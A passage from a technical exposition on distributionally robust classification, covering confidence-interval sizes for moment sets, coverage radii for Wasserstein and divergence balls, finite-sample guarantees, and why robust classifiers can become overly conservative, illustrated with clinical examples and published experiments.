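With $C=1$, 1,000 functions, two labels, 1,000 patients and 95% coverage, the half-width is about 0.15. Four times as many patients would halve it. The number of measurements per patient does not appear in the formula. The number of functions appears only inside a logarithm, so using a million functions instead of a thousand would increase the half-width only to 0.19.

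The formula applies only if the designer chose the features before seeing the data. If a program picks the most useful thresholds from the sample, the intervals must allow for every threshold it could have picked, and Mazuelas and colleagues give a separate formula for that case. Another version uses each feature's sample variance. In the example above, it gives a half-width of 0.087 for a feature with variance 0.01, but 0.21 for one with variance 0.25, which is wider than the simple formula gives.

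A half-width of 0.15 has a large effect on training. It adds 0.15 times the sum of the absolute coefficients to the objective, so a classifier whose absolute coefficients add up to 3 gets a penalty of 0.45, which is close to the 0.5 risk of guessing between two labels.

### Why much narrower intervals still work

In their experiments, Mazuelas and colleagues mostly used

$$\lambda_j=0.3\sqrt{v_j/n},$$

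where $v_j$ is the sample variance of the $j$-th feature. A feature bounded by 1 has a variance of at most 1, so with 1,000 patients this half-width is at most 0.0095, less than a fifteenth of 0.15. The square root is the standard error of the average. A sample mean falls within 0.3 standard errors of the true average only about 24% of the time, so a set with 2,000 such intervals will almost certainly exclude $p^*$.

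The minimax risk from training can nevertheless be close to a valid bound. The upper bound on the worst-case risk came from replacing the true averages with their estimates $\tau$ and allowing for an error of up to $\lambda$. If $\tau_\infty$ is the vector of true averages, one can use the actual error $|\tau_\infty-\tau|$ instead. For the learned rule $h$, with coefficients $\mu^*$ and computed minimax risk $\overline R$, this gives

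$$R(h)\ \le\ \overline R+\big(|\tau_\infty-\tau|-\lambda\big)^\top|\mu^*|.$$

An interval that is too narrow therefore weakens the bound only by its shortfall times the absolute value of that feature's coefficient. Intervals that are wider than necessary compensate for those that are too narrow.

The half-width of 0.15 has to cover the largest of 2,000 errors under any distribution, but the inequality depends only on their weighted sum. If the errors are normally distributed, their average size is about 0.8 standard errors. That exceeds a half-width of 0.3 standard errors by 0.5 standard errors, which is at most 0.016 with 1,000 patients. If the absolute coefficients add up to 3, the true error should exceed the computed risk by no more than about 0.05. This estimate is rough and somewhat optimistic, because training tends to favour features whose sampling errors make the classifier look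 good.

Mazuelas and colleagues also prove that the right-hand side is smallest when the half-widths equal the actual errors. Nobody can compute these errors, but a standard error is at most 0.032 here, so a half-width of 0.15 is nearly five standard errors. A half-width of 0.3 standard errors is usually closer to the actual error.

They therefore recommend different intervals for training and for certification. After training with narrow intervals, the user can compute the classifier's worst-case risk over the set with wide intervals, which gives a bound that holds with 95% probability. A quicker but looser method is to multiply the differences in half-width by the absolute coefficients and add the products to the minimax risk. In the example this adds about 0.42, so the quick method is of little use with Hoeffding intervals. Modern numerical methods give narrower confidence intervals.

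### More patients or better features

Let $R_\Phi$ be the minimax risk when the learner knows every feature average exactly. With the same features, no moment set that contains $p^*$ has a lower minimax risk. If the intervals have coverage $1-\delta$, then with at least that probability

$$R(h)\ \le\ R_\Phi+2\,\|\lambda\|_\infty\,\|\mu_\infty\|_1,$$

where $\|\lambda\|_\infty$ is the largest half-width and $\mu_\infty$ contains the coefficients that the learner would choose with exact averages. The excess over $R_\Phi$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$.

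But $R_\Phi$ can be far above the Bayes risk. At the clinic with readings of 0 and 1, it is 0.45 when the features record only the share and mean reading of each class, and adding patients will not lower it. Mazuelas and colleagues contrast their rate of $1/\sqrt n$ with the rate of $n^{-1/d}$ that others have proved for Wasserstein balls and inputs with $d$ measurements. The comparison favours moment sets, because their rate is for convergence to $R_\Phi$, which already includes the loss from poorly chosen features.

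Adding features as the sample grows closes this gap. Mazuelas and colleagues prove that, with random features of a characteristic kernel, the minimax risk classifier is universally consistent, meaning its error converges to the Bayes risk with probability 1 for any true distribution. A kernel is characteristic, as the Gaussian kernel is, if different distributions always differ in some feature average. The features must be bounded, and their number must grow without limit but no faster than some power of $n$. The half-widths must shrink to zero, but more slowly than $\sqrt{\log n/n}$, so that the set still contains $p^*$ with high probability.

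A half-width of 0.3 standard errors shrinks too fast to meet this last condition, so the theorem does not cover the setting used in the experiments. The theorem also gives no rate, so it cannot be used to work out how many patients are needed to come within, say, 0.05 of the Bayes risk. A rate is available if the list of features is fixed, but it describes how fast the error approaches a benchmark that may be poor and that improves only as the list grows.

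### What it takes for a ball to contain the true distribution

A Kullback-Leibler ball of reweightings never contains a continuous $p^*$. Exchanging the two distributions in the divergence lets the adversary put weight on patients outside the sample, but the ball still excludes $p^*$. As Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) point out in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, the adversary must still give positive probability to every training patient, and a continuous distribution assigns each of them probability zero.

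Coverage is possible when there are only a few kinds of patient. With one positive-or-negative test and two diagnoses, $p^*$ consists of four probabilities. For large samples, $n$ times the chi-square divergence between $p^*$ and the sample approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, so it exceeds 7.8 about 5% of the time. A radius of $7.8/n$ gives about 95% coverage. With ten such tests, there are 2,048 combinations of results and diagnosis. A sample of 1,000 patients leaves out at least 1,048 of them, and the ball excludes every $p^*$ that assigns a positive probability to any missing combination.

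A Wasserstein ball can contain a continuous distribution. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn apply a theorem of Fournier and Guillin to find the necessary radius. If $p^*$ has light tails, meaning that extreme values are exponentially rare, and the data have $d>2$ dimensions, then for large enough samples the radius

$$r=\Big(\frac{\log(c_1/\delta)}{c_2\,n}\Big)^{1/d}$$

gives coverage of at least $1-\delta$. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on $d$ and on the tails of $p^*$. Halving the radius takes $2^d$ times as much data, which in ten dimensions is 1,024 times as much.

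Kuhn and colleagues note that this rate is essentially the best possible. Any transport plan must move each part of $p^*$ at least as far as the nearest training patient. If patients are spread evenly over a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, that distance is on the order of $n^{-1/10}$, or about half a side for 1,000 patients. The table compares this with the half-width of the moment intervals in the example above.

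| Patients | Moment half-width | $n^{-1/10}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 4,000 | 0.075 | 0.44 |
| 1,024,000 | 0.0047 | 0.25 |

A radius of 0.5 would severely limit what a linear classifier could learn. Robust logistic regression with fixed labels adds $0.5\,\|\theta\|_*$ to the average loss, while a classifier with zero weights has a loss of $\log 2\approx0.69$. Any weight vector with a dual norm above 1.4 would therefore have a higher worst-case loss than zero weights, even if it fitted the sample perfectly.

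### Guarantees without coverage

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn themselves advise against using the coverage radius in practice. Its constants are loose, so the ball contains $p^*$ more often than intended. The formula also ignores what the sample reveals about $p^*$. In addition, the worst-case risk can be a valid upper bound even when $p^*$ lies outside the ball. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) describes coverage as sufficient but not necessary for a valid guarantee, and notes that the smallest radius with such a guarantee often shrinks much faster than the coverage radius as the sample grows.

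A theorem of Kantorovich and Rubinstein helps explain why covering $p^*$ requires such a large radius. The Wasserstein distance of order 1 between $p^*$ and the sample equals the largest difference between their averages of any function whose slope never exceeds 1. The radius must therefore be at least the sampling error of every such function at once, including functions that equal zero at every training patient and rise between them. But the learner only needs to control the losses of the classifiers it might choose. The sampling error of any one of these losses shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ in any dimension, provided the loss has finite variance.

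Linear classifiers were among the first to benefit. The loss of a linear classifier depends on a patient only through the label and the score, a single number. Kuhn and colleagues describe how Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and co-authors used this to obtain a finite-sample rate of $1/\sqrt n$. Blanchet and co-authors instead require only that the ball contain some distribution whose best classifier is also the best under $p^*$. This too gives a radius of order $1/\sqrt n$, but the result mostly concerns the limit as $n$ grows with the dimension fixed.

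Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, extended the finite-sample result to much more general losses. For Wasserstein balls of order between 1 and 2 and a radius of order $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors, the following holds with high probability for every classifier in the family at once:

$$\mathbb E_{p^*}[\ell]\ \le\ \max_{W(p,\hat p_n)\le r}\mathbb E_p[\ell]\;+\;\epsilon_n,$$

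where the remainder $\epsilon_n$ is of order $1/n$, again up to logarithmic factors. At order 2 and for a small radius, the root-mean-square size of the gradient takes the place that the steepest slope of the loss has in the penalty at order 1. Gao shows that the same quantities control the sampling error. A classifier whose loss varies steeply with the data has a less reliable average loss, but it also receives a larger penalty, so one radius can work for the whole family.

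Gao's result requires the loss to be Lipschitz or to have a Lipschitz gradient, depending on the order of the Wasserstein distance, which rules out the 0-1 loss. It also requires conditions on $p^*$, and the learner must limit the complexity of the family of rules, as in ERM. If the ambiguity set contained $p^*$, the bound would hold for every rule without this limit.

*Statistics of Robust Optimization* (Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong, 2016) applies the same idea to f-divergence balls, giving a guarantee for a single number, the smallest true risk that any classifier in the family achieves. A chi-square ball of radius $\rho/n$ is enough, where $\rho$ comes from a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, whatever the dimension of the data. With $\rho=2.71$, the probability that the smallest worst-case risk in the family is at least the smallest true risk tends to 95% as $n$ grows. A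 two-sided interval uses $\rho=3.84$ and takes its lower end from the most favourable reweighting in the ball. The result holds for every smooth $f$ with the same curvature at 1 as $(t-1)^2$.

For a single fixed classifier, this is close to a textbook confidence limit. If it misdiagnoses 10 of 100 patients, the radius is 0.0271 and the worst-case error is

$$0.10+\sqrt{0.0271\times0.09}\approx0.149,$$

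which is 1.645 standard errors above the training error. Kuhn and colleagues credit Lam (2019) with the corresponding result for the Kullback-Leibler divergence with its two distributions exchanged.

This guarantee is weaker than coverage in several ways. It holds only in the limit of large samples. The family must be small enough for the central limit theorem to apply to all its losses together, which rules out families that include memorising rules. The bound is also on the risk of the best classifier in the family, and the trained classifier's true risk may be higher. But Duchi and colleagues need only mild conditions on the tails of the data, and their results also hold for some kinds of dependent observations. Chi-square balls also have finite-sample bounds, which Kuhn and colleagues trace to Duchi and Namkoong. These shrink like $1/\sqrt n$, or like $1/n$ when the loss has enough curvature.

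According to Kuhn and colleagues, Blanchet and Shapiro showed that a radius of order $1/\sqrt n$ is a threshold for the effect of robustness on the learned parameters. If the radius shrinks faster, the effect becomes negligible relative to the sampling error and the method behaves like ERM. At exactly this rate, robustness shifts the parameters by an amount comparable to the sampling error. If the radius shrinks more slowly, as a Wasserstein radius chosen for coverage always does in more than two dimensions, the shape of the ball determines the result. For a chi-square ball, the threshold is a radius of order $1/n$, because the penalty grows with the square root of the radius.

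### When a relative-entropy ball is the least conservative choice

Suppose that a method uses the sample to predict a classifier's expected loss. The prediction disappoints if the true expected loss turns out to be higher. Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017), in *From Data to Decisions*, look for the lowest predictions for which the probability of disappointment falls at least as fast as $e^{-rn}$. They prove that the unique solution is the worst-case risk over a ball of radius $r$ in relative entropy, another name for the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The ball contains every distribution $p$ with

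$$\sum_z\hat p_n(z)\log\frac{\hat p_n(z)}{p(z)}\le r,$$

so the sample comes first in the divergence and $p$ second.

The reason is easiest to see when there are finitely many kinds of patient. By Sanov's theorem, the probability that a sample from $p$ resembles $\hat p_n$ is roughly $e^{-nD}$, where $D$ is the sum above. If a method predicts less than the worst-case risk for some sample, then some $p$ with $D<r$ has a higher expected loss than the prediction. The probability of drawing a similar sample from that $p$ falls more slowly than $e^{-rn}$, so the method underestimates the expected loss too often.

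Suppose a classifier misdiagnoses 10% of the sample, and let $r=0.01$. The worst-case error is about 14.8%. For a fixed classifier, the probability that the true error exceeds this prediction is at most $e^{-3}\approx0.05$ with 300 patients and at most 0.00005 with 1,000. But if the training error is still 10% with a million patients, the prediction is still 14.8%, although the true error is almost certainly very close to 10%. Kuhn and colleagues note this lack of consistency, and report that Bennouna and Van Parys restored consistency by letting the probability of exceeding the prediction fall more slowly as the sample grows.

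The optimality result therefore compares methods that must all meet the same exponential rate of decrease in the probability of disappointment, when the data come from $p^*$ itself. It does not show that a relative-entropy ball produces the most accurate classifier, or that it is better than a Wasserstein ball for a hospital with a new scanner. *Asymptotic Optimality in Data-Driven Decision Making* (2025) extends the approach to data from several similar sources. It replaces the relative entropy to a single distribution with the smallest relative entropy to any distribution within a fixed distance of that one, which enlarges the set.

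### A fixed radius for real change

When the radius stays fixed to guard against real change, the natural benchmark is the worst-case risk over a ball around $p^*$, while training can only use a ball around the sample. Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, bound the difference between the two. For losses between 0 and $\beta$, they show that the minimax risk around the sample falls short of the minimax risk around $p^*$ by $2D_n+\epsilon$ or more with probability at most

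$$e^{-2n\epsilon^2/\beta^2},$$

and the same bound applies in the other direction. Here $D_n$ measures the complexity of the family of losses and shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ if that complexity is limited. With 1,000 patients and $\beta=1$, a probability of 5% corresponds to $\epsilon\approx0.039$.

By a second theorem, with 95% probability for the same 1,000 patients, the trained classifier's worst-case risk around $p^*$ is within $4D_n+0.077$ of the lowest in the family. This assumes that the solver found the minimum. If the new hospital's distribution lies within the ball around $p^*$, the classifier's risk at that hospital cannot exceed its worst-case risk.

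Neither bound depends on the radius. An earlier bound for Wasserstein balls of order $q$ contained a factor of $1/r^{q-1}$, which is 100 at order 2 and a radius of 0.01. Other earlier bounds did not tend to zero as the sample grew. Birrell and Shen also allow transport costs that earlier work did not cover, such as one that is zero up to some distance and positive beyond it. They find that moving from ordinary to robust training usually weakens the statistical bounds only modestly. If the transport cost grows like the $q$-th power of the distance beyond that threshold, the multiplier $\lambda$ adds about as much complexity as $q$ extra parameters.

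The theorems assume that the loss is bounded and Lipschitz in the input and that labels cannot change, so they do not apply to the 0-1 loss or to mislabelled patients. They also take the radius as given. If the new hospital differs by more than $r$, the bound does not apply to the classifier's risk there.

Birrell and Shen prove a similar result for sets that allow both transport and reweighting. Their bound adds a term $e^{-2n(p_y-p_0)^2}$ for each class $y$, where $p_y$ is the class's share and $p_0$ is a constant below the smallest share. For a class that makes up 5% of patients and $p_0=0.025$, the term is 0.29 with 1,000 patients and 0.002 with 5,000. A smaller $p_0$ reduces the term but weakens another part of the bound. Because the adversary can concentrate weight on a rare class, the sample must contain enough examples of it.

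Expected change is easier to describe with a moment set. If the sampling error of an average is at most 0.03 and the designer expects the average to differ by at most 0.10 at the new hospital, a half-width of 0.13 covers both. The designer has to make such a judgement for every feature, but doctors may know something about each quantity, such as the share of patients who are ill.

### Letting data choose the radius

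Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn recommend choosing a Wasserstein radius by cross-validation or by the bootstrap, which resamples the training data. Cross-validation trains the classifier at several radii on part of the data, measures its loss on the rest, repeats this for different splits and keeps the radius with the lowest average loss. This suits sampling error but is a poor guide to real change, because the held-out patients come from the same hospital as the others, so a radius large enough for a different hospital will look too cautious. Even a few hundred records from a second hospital would be more informative.

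A radius chosen in this way has no guaranteed coverage, so the worst-case risk is no longer a certified bound. Hoeffding's inequality can give one instead if some patients are held out from both training and the choice of radius. With 200 such patients, the true error is at most 0.087 above the measured error with 95% probability. This bound needs no ambiguity set, but it leaves less data for training.

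Moment sets may need less tuning. Mazuelas and colleagues found that the factor of 0.3 did not depend strongly on the dataset, whereas Wasserstein logistic regression needed its radius tuned for each dataset to give reliable and tight bounds.

Guo (2026), in *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trains a neural network to choose a new radius for each decision. The application is investment rather than classification. Each day the network forecasts seven scenarios for the returns of 20 American shares and uses recent returns and volatility to set the radius of a Wasserstein ball around them. Training pushes the radius towards the 90% quantile of the forecast error, while also penalising large radii and poor investment results. The main comparison is with a method that uses the same forecasts but one fixed radius, chosen on validation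 data.

Over 515 test days, the learned radius averaged 24.3, against 35.4 for the fixed one. The annualised return was 26.3% with the learned radius and 27.5% with the fixed one, and the Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to volatility, was 1.30 against 1.34. The fixed radius, which is the simpler method, did slightly better overall, but the learned radius did slightly better when markets were falling. These differences are small and come from one set of shares, so they do not establish which method is better.

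The actual return also fell within the learned radius of the forecast on only about 76% of days, short of the 90% target. This coverage concerns single outcomes, whereas the coverage that bounds a classifier's risk concerns whether the set contains $p^*$. When Guo removed the part of the training objective that pushes the radius towards the 90% quantile, the radius collapsed, coverage of single outcomes fell to zero and the portfolio lost 10.6% a year.

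## Why a robust classifier becomes too cautious

People call a robust classifier conservative for three reasons. Its risk bound may lie far above its actual error. It may make more mistakes than an ordinarily trained classifier when the data distribution has not changed. Or it may ignore its inputs and treat every patient alike, for example by tossing a coin.

A loose error bound and a useless classifier are faults that can occur separately. A classifier that misdiagnoses 10% of patients has a worst-case error of 31% over a chi-square ball of radius 0.5, but changing the ball's size doesn't change its predictions. A coin toss between two diagnoses has a worst-case error and a true error of 50%, so its bound is tight even though the classifier is useless.

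Lower average accuracy is a sign of excessive caution only if it brings no benefit. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) compared ordinary training with conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which minimises the average loss on the worst fraction of the sample. When the task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, CVaR lowered average accuracy from 95.0% to 82.8% but raised accuracy on the worst group from 53.9% to 66.4%. Some users would accept that exchange. When the task was to predict whether offenders would reoffend, CVaR brought no such benefit, as average accuracy fell from 69.3% to 68.5% and worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 68.2%.

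### Loose bounds and good classifiers

Training compares classifiers, so only the differences between their worst-case risks matter. *Rejoinder* (2020), part of a debate about learning treatment rules from data, points out that adding the same constant to every rule's objective would not change which rule is chosen. A Wasserstein ball can add such a constant. With the hinge or logistic loss and fixed labels, it adds $r\|\theta\|_*$ to the average loss. If the designer allows only weight vectors of norm 1, this term is $r$ for every classifier, so robust training picks the same one as ERM. Under the 0-1 loss, a chi-square ball adds different amounts to different classifiers but keeps their order, as long as the worst-case error is below 1.

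A classifier with a looser error bound can have a lower actual error. In experiments by Mazuelas and colleagues, the bounds for randomised minimax risk classifiers differed from the actual error by around 0.05, and those for the deterministic versions by around 0.1. The deterministic versions had a lower error on nine of ten datasets and the same error on the tenth.

The bound may also fail to distinguish a good classifier from a bad one. Return to the clinic where half the patients are healthy with a reading of 0 and half are ill with a reading of 1, and where fixing the share and mean reading of each class gave a minimax risk of 0.45. One solution gives the label "ill" a score of $x/10$ at reading $x$ and the label "healthy" a score of $1-cx$, and every $c\ge0.1$ is equally good. The classifier divides the positive scores by their sum:

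- With $c=0.1$, it calls a patient with a reading of 1 ill with probability 0.1, so its true error is 0.45.
- With $c=1$, the score for "healthy" at that reading is 0, so it always calls the patient ill and its true error is 0.

Both classifiers have the same bound. If the mean reading of healthy patients has even a small tolerance, the L1 penalty makes the smaller coefficient optimal, even though it gives the worse classifier.

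### The populations behind the worst case

A moment set contains populations that look nothing like the sample but share its averages. Nguyen, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Optimistic Distributionally Robust Optimization for Nonparametric Likelihood Approximation*, give an example with a single measurement. In one distribution, half the readings are −1 and half are 1. In another, 10% are −2, 40% are −0.5, 40% are 0.5 and 10% are 2. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, so a set that fixes only the mean and variance is the same for both. It also contains every distribution of the form

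$$\Big(1-\frac1{k^2}\Big)\delta_0+\frac1{2k^2}\big(\delta_k+\delta_{-k}\big),\qquad k=1,2,3,\dots$$

At $k=10$, 99% of the readings are 0 and the rest are −10 or 10.

Suppose that a sample has equal numbers of healthy patients, all with a reading of −1, and ill patients, all with a reading of 1. A classifier that calls a patient ill if the reading is above 0 makes no mistakes on this sample. The moment set includes distributions in which nearly everyone is an ill patient with a reading of 0, so the worst-case error can be arbitrarily close to 1. With a Wasserstein ball of budget 0.05, the worst-case error is only 0.05, because an ill patient's reading has to move a distance of 1 to be misclassified. With a chi-square ball, the worst-case error is 0.

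The chi-square ball does worse when some diagnoses in the sample are wrong. If 5% are wrong, the correctly labelled patients form a population at a chi-square divergence of $0.05/0.95\approx0.053$ from the sample, so a ball of that radius contains this clean population. It also contains a population in which 10% of diagnoses are wrong, since the adversary can raise a share $e$ by $\sqrt{\rho\,e(1-e)}$, which here is 0.05. If the mislabelled patients have the highest losses, the adversary chooses the second population. A ball large enough to include the clean population therefore also lets the adversary double the contamination, which supports the view of Li and colleagues that contaminated training data need a more direct remedy. A cap on the weights can be even harsher, since a cap of 10 lets the same 5% receive half of all the weight.

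Zhai and colleagues tested this explanation on the reoffending data. They repeatedly trained an ordinary network and deleted the 200 examples with the highest loss, until they had removed 1,000 of the 5,049. CVaR and chi-square training, which had been unstable and less accurate than ERM, then became stable and accurate. When the researchers flipped 20% of the remaining labels, ERM got slightly worse and both robust methods got much worse. The deletions alone would be weak evidence, since high-loss examples can be correct but difficult, but the flipped labels are better evidence because they were known errors. *Stochastic Re-weighted Gradient Descent via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) likewise reports that outliers often make robust training unstable.

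Some divergence balls let the adversary put probability on patients outside the sample, however implausible they are. Nguyen and colleagues show that when the sample distribution is the first argument of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the adversary can give any single unseen patient a probability of up to $1-e^{-\rho}$. At $\rho=0.05$ this is 4.9%, whether the patient is one year older than someone in the sample or 300 years older. Subramanyam, El Tonbari and Kim (2021), in *Data-Driven Two-Stage Conic Optimization with Zero-One Uncertainties*, object that divergence balls can exclude the true distribution while including pathological ones. *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (2019) notes that, for a total variation ball that admits new points, the worst-case distribution typically pushes outliers in the data even further out, which magnifies their influence.

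A Wasserstein ball allows patients unlike anyone in the sample, but only with small probability. With a budget of 0.05 at order 1, patients who differ by at least 10 from everyone in the sample can have a total probability of at most 0.5%. This is still enough to affect training, because the norm penalty comes from placing such small fractions of patients where no real patient lies.

### When the learner gives up

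A minimax risk classifier guesses uniformly among $k$ labels when its best coefficients are all zero, which gives a minimax risk of $1-1/k$. This happens exactly when the set contains a population in which every label is equally likely at every input. With two labels, a separate copy of each feature for each label and the same tolerance $\lambda_j$ on both copies, the condition is

$$\lambda_j\ \ge\ \tfrac12\,|\tau_{1j}-\tau_{2j}|\quad\text{for every feature } j.$$

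If the tolerance is large enough, the adversary can keep the sample's inputs and assign the diagnoses by coin toss. Suppose that the two diagnoses are equally common and a feature averages 0.2 among healthy patients and 0.7 among ill ones. Each label has its own copy of the feature, which is set to zero for patients with the other label, so the two copies average 0.1 and 0.35 over the whole sample. The coin toss moves both averages to 0.225, so a tolerance of 0.125 is enough to make the feature useless. The Hoeffding half-width for 1,000 patients and 1,000 functions was 0.15, which is larger than that.

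For Wasserstein logistic regression with fixed labels and no intercept, compare slopes at $\theta=0$. The logistic loss has slope $-1/2$ at a margin of zero, so moving the weights away from zero in a direction $v$ changes the average loss at the rate $-\frac12 v^\top\frac1n\sum_i y_ix_i$. The penalty rises at the rate $r\|v\|_*$. No direction lowers the total once

$$r\ \ge\ \frac12\,\Big\|\frac1n\sum_i y_ix_i\Big\|,$$

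where the norm is the one that measures distance between inputs. From then on every weight is zero and the classifier gives each diagnosis probability 0.5. With an unpenalised intercept, it gives every patient the overall share of ill patients instead. If that share is $\pi$, the same calculation puts the threshold at $\pi(1-\pi)$ times the distance between the mean inputs of the two classes, which is a quarter of that distance when the classes are equally common.

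This threshold can easily be smaller than the radius needed for coverage. For 1,000 patients spread over a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, the radius had to be on the order of 0.5. If the two classes are equally common and their means differ by 0.3 in every measurement, the means are about 0.95 apart and the threshold is 0.24. Reducing $n^{-1/10}$ to 0.24 would take well over a million patients.

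Chi-square training with the logistic loss produces a classifier that ignores the inputs when the adversary can choose weights that make the weighted average of $y_ix_i$ zero. If a linear classifier without an intercept separates the sample perfectly, no such weights exist, so the trained classifier uses the inputs at every radius.

For the 100 patients in the worked example, let $x$ be a patient's position relative to the old boundary, and let the learner choose a single weight $\theta$ for the score $\theta x$. The signed distance is then $yx$, which is −0.25 for ten patients, 0.25 for thirty and 1 for sixty. Its mean is 0.65.

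| Set and loss | Size at which the weight becomes zero |
|---|---|
| Moment set on the average of $yx$, 0-1 loss | Tolerance of 0.65 |
| Chi-square ball, logistic loss | Radius of 2.33 |
| Wasserstein ball, logistic loss, any input possible | Radius of 0.325 |
| The same, with inputs only between −1 and 1 | Radius of 0.65 |
| Wasserstein ball, logistic loss, any input possible, labels may flip at a distance of 0.5 | Radius of 0.16 |

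In the chi-square case, the adversary gives half the weight to the ten patients at −0.25, half to the thirty at 0.25 and none to the others. When labels can be flipped, it flips the labels of 32.5 of the sixty patients at 1, which brings the average of $yx$ to zero and uses $0.325\times0.5\approx0.16$ of the budget. The two Wasserstein rows without label flips differ in whether the adversary can use impossible inputs. If inputs must stay between −1 and 1, it has to lower the average all the way to zero. Half that budget is enough when inputs can take any value, because the logistic loss is twice as steep far on the wrong side of the boundary as at a score of zero.

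Under the 0-1 loss, a chi-square ball causes a different kind of failure, because it cannot rank classifiers whose worst-case error is 1. A classifier with training error $e$ reaches that point at

$$\rho=\frac{1-e}{e},$$

which is 9 for $e=0.1$. A learner that may also toss a coin has reason to do so much earlier. The coin's worst-case error is 0.5, and the classifier with 10% training error exceeds this for any radius above 1.78. The radius of 81 that Hashimoto and colleagues use to protect groups of 10% is too large for comparing classifiers by worst-case 0-1 error unless their errors are below about 1.2%. This is one reason why such methods train with a surrogate loss.

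Frogner, Claici and colleagues (2019), in *Incorporating Unlabeled Data into Distributionally-Robust Learning*, observed the collapse on real data. They trained Wasserstein logistic regression at increasing radii on 20 labelled examples from a breast cancer dataset. The classifier's highest confidence in any prediction fell to 0.5 at a radius far too small for the ball to include the test distribution. The radius with the best test performance was about 1% of the distance to that distribution.

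Frogner and colleagues tested several two-class problems with up to 1,000 labelled examples, setting the radius just large enough for the ball to contain the full dataset's distribution. On all but one problem, the classifier gave both classes equal probability and its bound was no better than for guessing. Cross-validation avoids this by choosing a much smaller radius, but the guarantee is lost. In these tests, a classifier trained for one radius could also do badly on distributions only slightly outside the ball. Frogner and colleagues attribute the excessive caution to unrealistic input distributions in the set, and use unlabelled data to exclude them.

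### Better features for a moment set

Constraining one more average can rule out many implausible populations. In Nguyen and colleagues' example, the average fourth power of the readings is 1 for the two-point distribution, 3.25 for the four-point one and $k^2$ for the distributions concentrated at 0. If the set fixes the averages of $x$, $x^2$ and $x^4$ at 0, 1 and 1, then $x^2$ has mean 1 and variance 0, so every reading is −1 or 1 and only the original two-point distribution remains.

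Averages estimated from real data need tolerances, and average fourth powers are hard to estimate. A single reading of 10 adds 10,000 to the sum, so a few extreme patients can dominate the sample mean. A bounded feature, such as the share of readings between −0.5 and 0.5, is safer. That share is zero in the two-point sample, so if the set keeps it within 0.05 of its sample value, the adversary can put at most 5% of patients at a reading of 0.

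A minimax risk classifier guesses only if a condition holds for every feature, so one good feature is also enough to prevent guessing. Adding features widens the intervals only slightly, so finding features whose averages differ between the classes is harder than keeping the intervals narrow.

### Trimming before reweighting

For divergence balls, Zhai and colleagues propose discarding the examples with the highest losses before the adversary chooses its weights. They assume that a fraction $\epsilon$ of the training data comes from an arbitrary distribution of outliers. At each step, their method sorts the losses in a mini-batch, drops the highest fraction $\epsilon$ of them and applies the usual dual formula to the rest.

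The four patients with losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.4 had a worst-case risk of 0.67 at a chi-square radius of 0.1. If the last patient's label is wrong and the learner first drops that patient, the remaining losses have a mean of 0.2 and the worst-case risk is 0.23. The learner chooses again at every step which examples to drop, so an example dropped early can return later.

The table gives accuracy on the worst group, in percent.

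| Task | ERM | CVaR | CVaR with trimming | Chi-square | Chi-square with trimming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 | 67.3 | 69.2 |
| Hair colour | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 | 67.8 | 68.3 |
| Toxic comments | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 | 65.6 | 67.2 |

Trimming raised every figure, although the gain for chi-square training on hair colour is well within the margin of error. Average accuracy in that case fell from 83.9% to 82.2%, although Zhai and colleagues write that trimming consistently improved it. Training also became steadier. On the hair-colour task, the standard deviation of average accuracy across passes through the data fell from 11.5 to 4.0 percentage points for CVaR and from 8.9 to 1.6 for chi-square. In all these comparisons, the researchers used group labels in the validation data to select the final model. None of the selection methods they tried without such labels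 was satisfactory.

Some sensitivity to outliers is unavoidable. If the loss has a bounded fourth moment, the excess worst-case risk after trimming is at most of order $\epsilon^{3/4}$ for CVaR and $\epsilon^{1/4}$ for chi-square, and Zhai and colleagues prove that no method can improve on these rates in general. At $\epsilon=0.01$, the rates are about 0.03 for CVaR and 0.32 for chi-square, ignoring constants. A chi-square ball is therefore the riskier choice when the labels are unreliable.

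A high loss may come from a wrong label or from a rare kind of patient whom the classifier serves badly. The smallest group in the hair-colour data made up about 0.8% of the images, so trimming the 1% with the highest loss could in principle remove the whole group. Worst-group accuracy on this data was highest with about 0.5% trimmed and fell when the share grew too large. CVaR worked best when its adversary concentrated on about 25% of the data, far more than 0.8%, so the best-performing ambiguity set did not include the distribution made up of the smallest group alone.

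*Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026) applies the same combination to models that predict how long patients survive. The method chooses weights that minimise the loss, and an adversary then changes those weights, within limits, to increase it. When the total loss is a sum over patients, the solution trims the highest losses and raises the weights of the highest that remain. The standard Cox loss is not such a sum, so the method finds the weights with gradient steps.

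A learner can also reverse the reweighting. *Stochastic Re-weighted Gradient Descent via Distributionally Robust Optimization* describes earlier work that limits the effect of corrupted data by making $\lambda$ negative in the Kullback-Leibler weights, which are proportional to $e^{\ell_i/\lambda}$. At $\lambda=-1$, a patient whose loss is 0.7 higher than another's counts about half as much. This amounts to training on a favourable distribution instead of the worst one, and Kuhn and colleagues note that many estimators from robust statistics arise this way. Reversing the weights protects against bad labels but also reduces the weight of any real group with high losses.

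### Costs that rule out impossible moves

A Wasserstein learner can be less cautious at the same radius if the transport cost rules out impossible patients. In the example with 100 patients, restricting inputs to between −1 and 1 doubled the radius at which the learner gave up. An infinite cost for changing a patient's age or blood group has a similar effect on those measurements.

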